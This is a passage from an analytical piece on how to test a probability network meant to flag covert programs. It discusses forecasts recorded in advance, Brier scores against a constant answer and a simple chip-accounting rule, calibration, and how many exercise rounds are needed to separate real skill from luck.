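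All retrospective tests have the same hindsight problem as the nuclear ones, and only forecasts recorded in advance avoid it. A forecast that a particular country has a covert program might never be settled, so the forecasts should concern events that somebody will observe, such as whether an inspection of a named site will find undeclared chips or whether prosecutors will charge a certain company within a year. Inspectors should also visit some sites that the network rates as harmless, because otherwise nobody will discover what it missed. The probability tables will change several times a year, so the modelers should keep a frozen copy of each version. Otherwise, a two-year test would score a mixture of four or five different networks.

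### A score and something to beat

A suitable measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p that the network gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if there was a program and 0 if there was not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If 5% of the cases are programs, always answering 5% scores 0.0475. Any network has to beat that baseline, but the Pacific Northwest team never calculated the equivalent figure for its own data. As a rough guide, a single indicator from the table above lowers the score to 0.039, an improvement of 18%, when lawful agent work is rare. When lawful agent work is common, the improvement is less than 1%. Under a licensing rule that companies obey, it is 53%, so the rule would improve accuracy more than any refinement of the network.

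To justify having dozens of nodes, a network should do better than both a constant answer and a simple rule that anyone could apply, such as raising the probability only when an organization has chips that it can't account for. If the network does no better than the chip rule, the other nodes add work but no information. A third comparison would be with experienced analysts who have the same files.

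A reasonable standard for success would be a Brier score at least a fifth lower than the chip rule's, and no worse than the analysts', on cases the modelers had not seen. The probabilities should also be well calibrated, so that about a quarter of the cases rated between 20% and 30% turn out to be programs.

Meeting this standard convincingly would take more than a few rounds. In an exercise where half the rounds contain a project, always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the chip rule scores 0.20 and the network 0.16, and the gap varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 40 rounds, the standard error of the average gap is 0.03, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be luck. After 100 rounds, the standard error is 0.02, and the difference is about twice that. At one paper round a week, 100 rounds would take about two years. The tables would need revising at least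 four times in that period, so several teams would have to work in parallel.
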